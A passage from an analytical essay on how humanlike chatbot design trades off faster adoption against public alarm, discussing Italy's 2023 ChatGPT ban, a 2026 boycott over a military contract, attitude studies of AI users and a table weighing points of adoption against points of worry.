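The formula describes smooth changes, but governments can intervene suddenly. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country for several weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched Google more for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, and increased their use of a tool for evading blocks on the anonymity network Tor, and that individual productivity recovered fairly quickly. A ban can therefore reduce the official number of users much more than actual use. Limits on particular features, such as California's rules for companion chatbots, would instead reduce h while leaving the product available.

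The formula also leaves out alarm among non-users, which is a bigger omission. In the formula, humanlike design adds alarm in proportion to use, but people can worry about a product they have only read about. Pew's figure for concern jumped before most Americans had used ChatGPT and then stayed flat as use spread, when one would expect it to keep rising if alarm rose steadily with use.

The alarmed people may also be the ones who haven't adopted yet. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive, though non-users made up only 6.5% of the sample. If calm people adopt first, the remaining non-users will be harder to persuade, and c should rise over time instead of staying at 0.4. Worried non-users can also discourage their friends. *The Bass diffusion model* (2024) describes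 simulations in which some relationships are hostile, so that one person's adoption makes another less likely to adopt. The more such relationships there were, the fewer people adopted in the end.

Competition complicates the formula because worried people can switch products instead of giving up AI. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide AI for the US military's classified networks after its rival Anthropic refused the same deal on ethical grounds. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February. Anthropic's chatbot then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

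These figures don't show how many people left, since a large percentage increase can start from a small number. ChatGPT's weekly users kept growing worldwide over the following months. The boycott was about a military contract, not a humanlike manner, but it shows why c could be high for one company and close to zero for AI as a whole. Langrené and colleagues describe versions of the Bass model with rival brands, and others in which people stop using a product. A serious forecast for a chatbot would need both features.

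Adoption can also change how worried people are, regardless of how humanlike the product seems. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a US state transportation department who tried Microsoft's Copilot. After the trial, their concerns about accuracy and privacy fell, while concerns about job skills and changes in working practices grew. Among employees whose outlook on the tool held steady or improved, the share with concerns about skills and working practices rose from 20% to 43%. A single measure of alarm would not show these opposing changes.

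*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year and found that they came to rate themselves as more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. Their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. Neither study compared its participants with people who didn't use AI, so news or changes in the technology could explain some of the shifts.

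If using any chatbot calms people by the same amount, the point at which humanlike design starts to slow growth doesn't change, because the plain version calms its users too. But a humanlike product that spreads faster would also calm people sooner. This would partly undermine Herd's plan, since the agents meant to alarm the public would also get people used to AI.

### Weighing adoption against alarm

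Adoption and alarm have no common unit. Adoption is measured in users or months saved, while alarm is measured as the share of people who are worried. The formula doesn't solve this, because c only measures how much alarm reduces growth, not whether the alarm is good or bad in itself.

Suppose 60% of people would use a plain chatbot and 50% of the public would be worried about AI. With a humanlike version, 65% would use it and 54% would be worried. The net effect of these 5 extra points of adoption and 4 extra points of worry depends on the value of each point:

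| Value of one point of adoption | Value of one point of worry | Net effect of humanlike design |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| +1 | −2 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 + 4 = +4 |
| −1 | +1 | −5 + 4 = −1 |

The first two rows suit people who want AI to spread and the public to stay calm, and who disagree only about how much calm matters. The last two suit people who share Herd's view that alarm is useful. Those two rows lead to opposite conclusions because faster adoption counts as a harm in the fourth, where the concern is that it could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Herd's hesitation comes from the same trade-off. A better experiment could replace the 5 and the 4 with measured numbers, but it wouldn't settle which row to use.

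Evidence about AI itself could help people choose. Worry is more useful if the danger is real, people have identified it correctly, and they can still do something about it. More worry about losing control of AI might lead to useful safety rules, but if the worry is about a harmless use, it might only stop someone from getting help. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control has little reason to want either kind of worry.

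A company would leave most of this out of its own calculation. Alarm affects its growth only through c. If worried people keep using the product, or if regulators never respond, c is close to zero and the company loses almost nothing, however large b is. It would then have little commercial reason to find out how much its design alarms the public.
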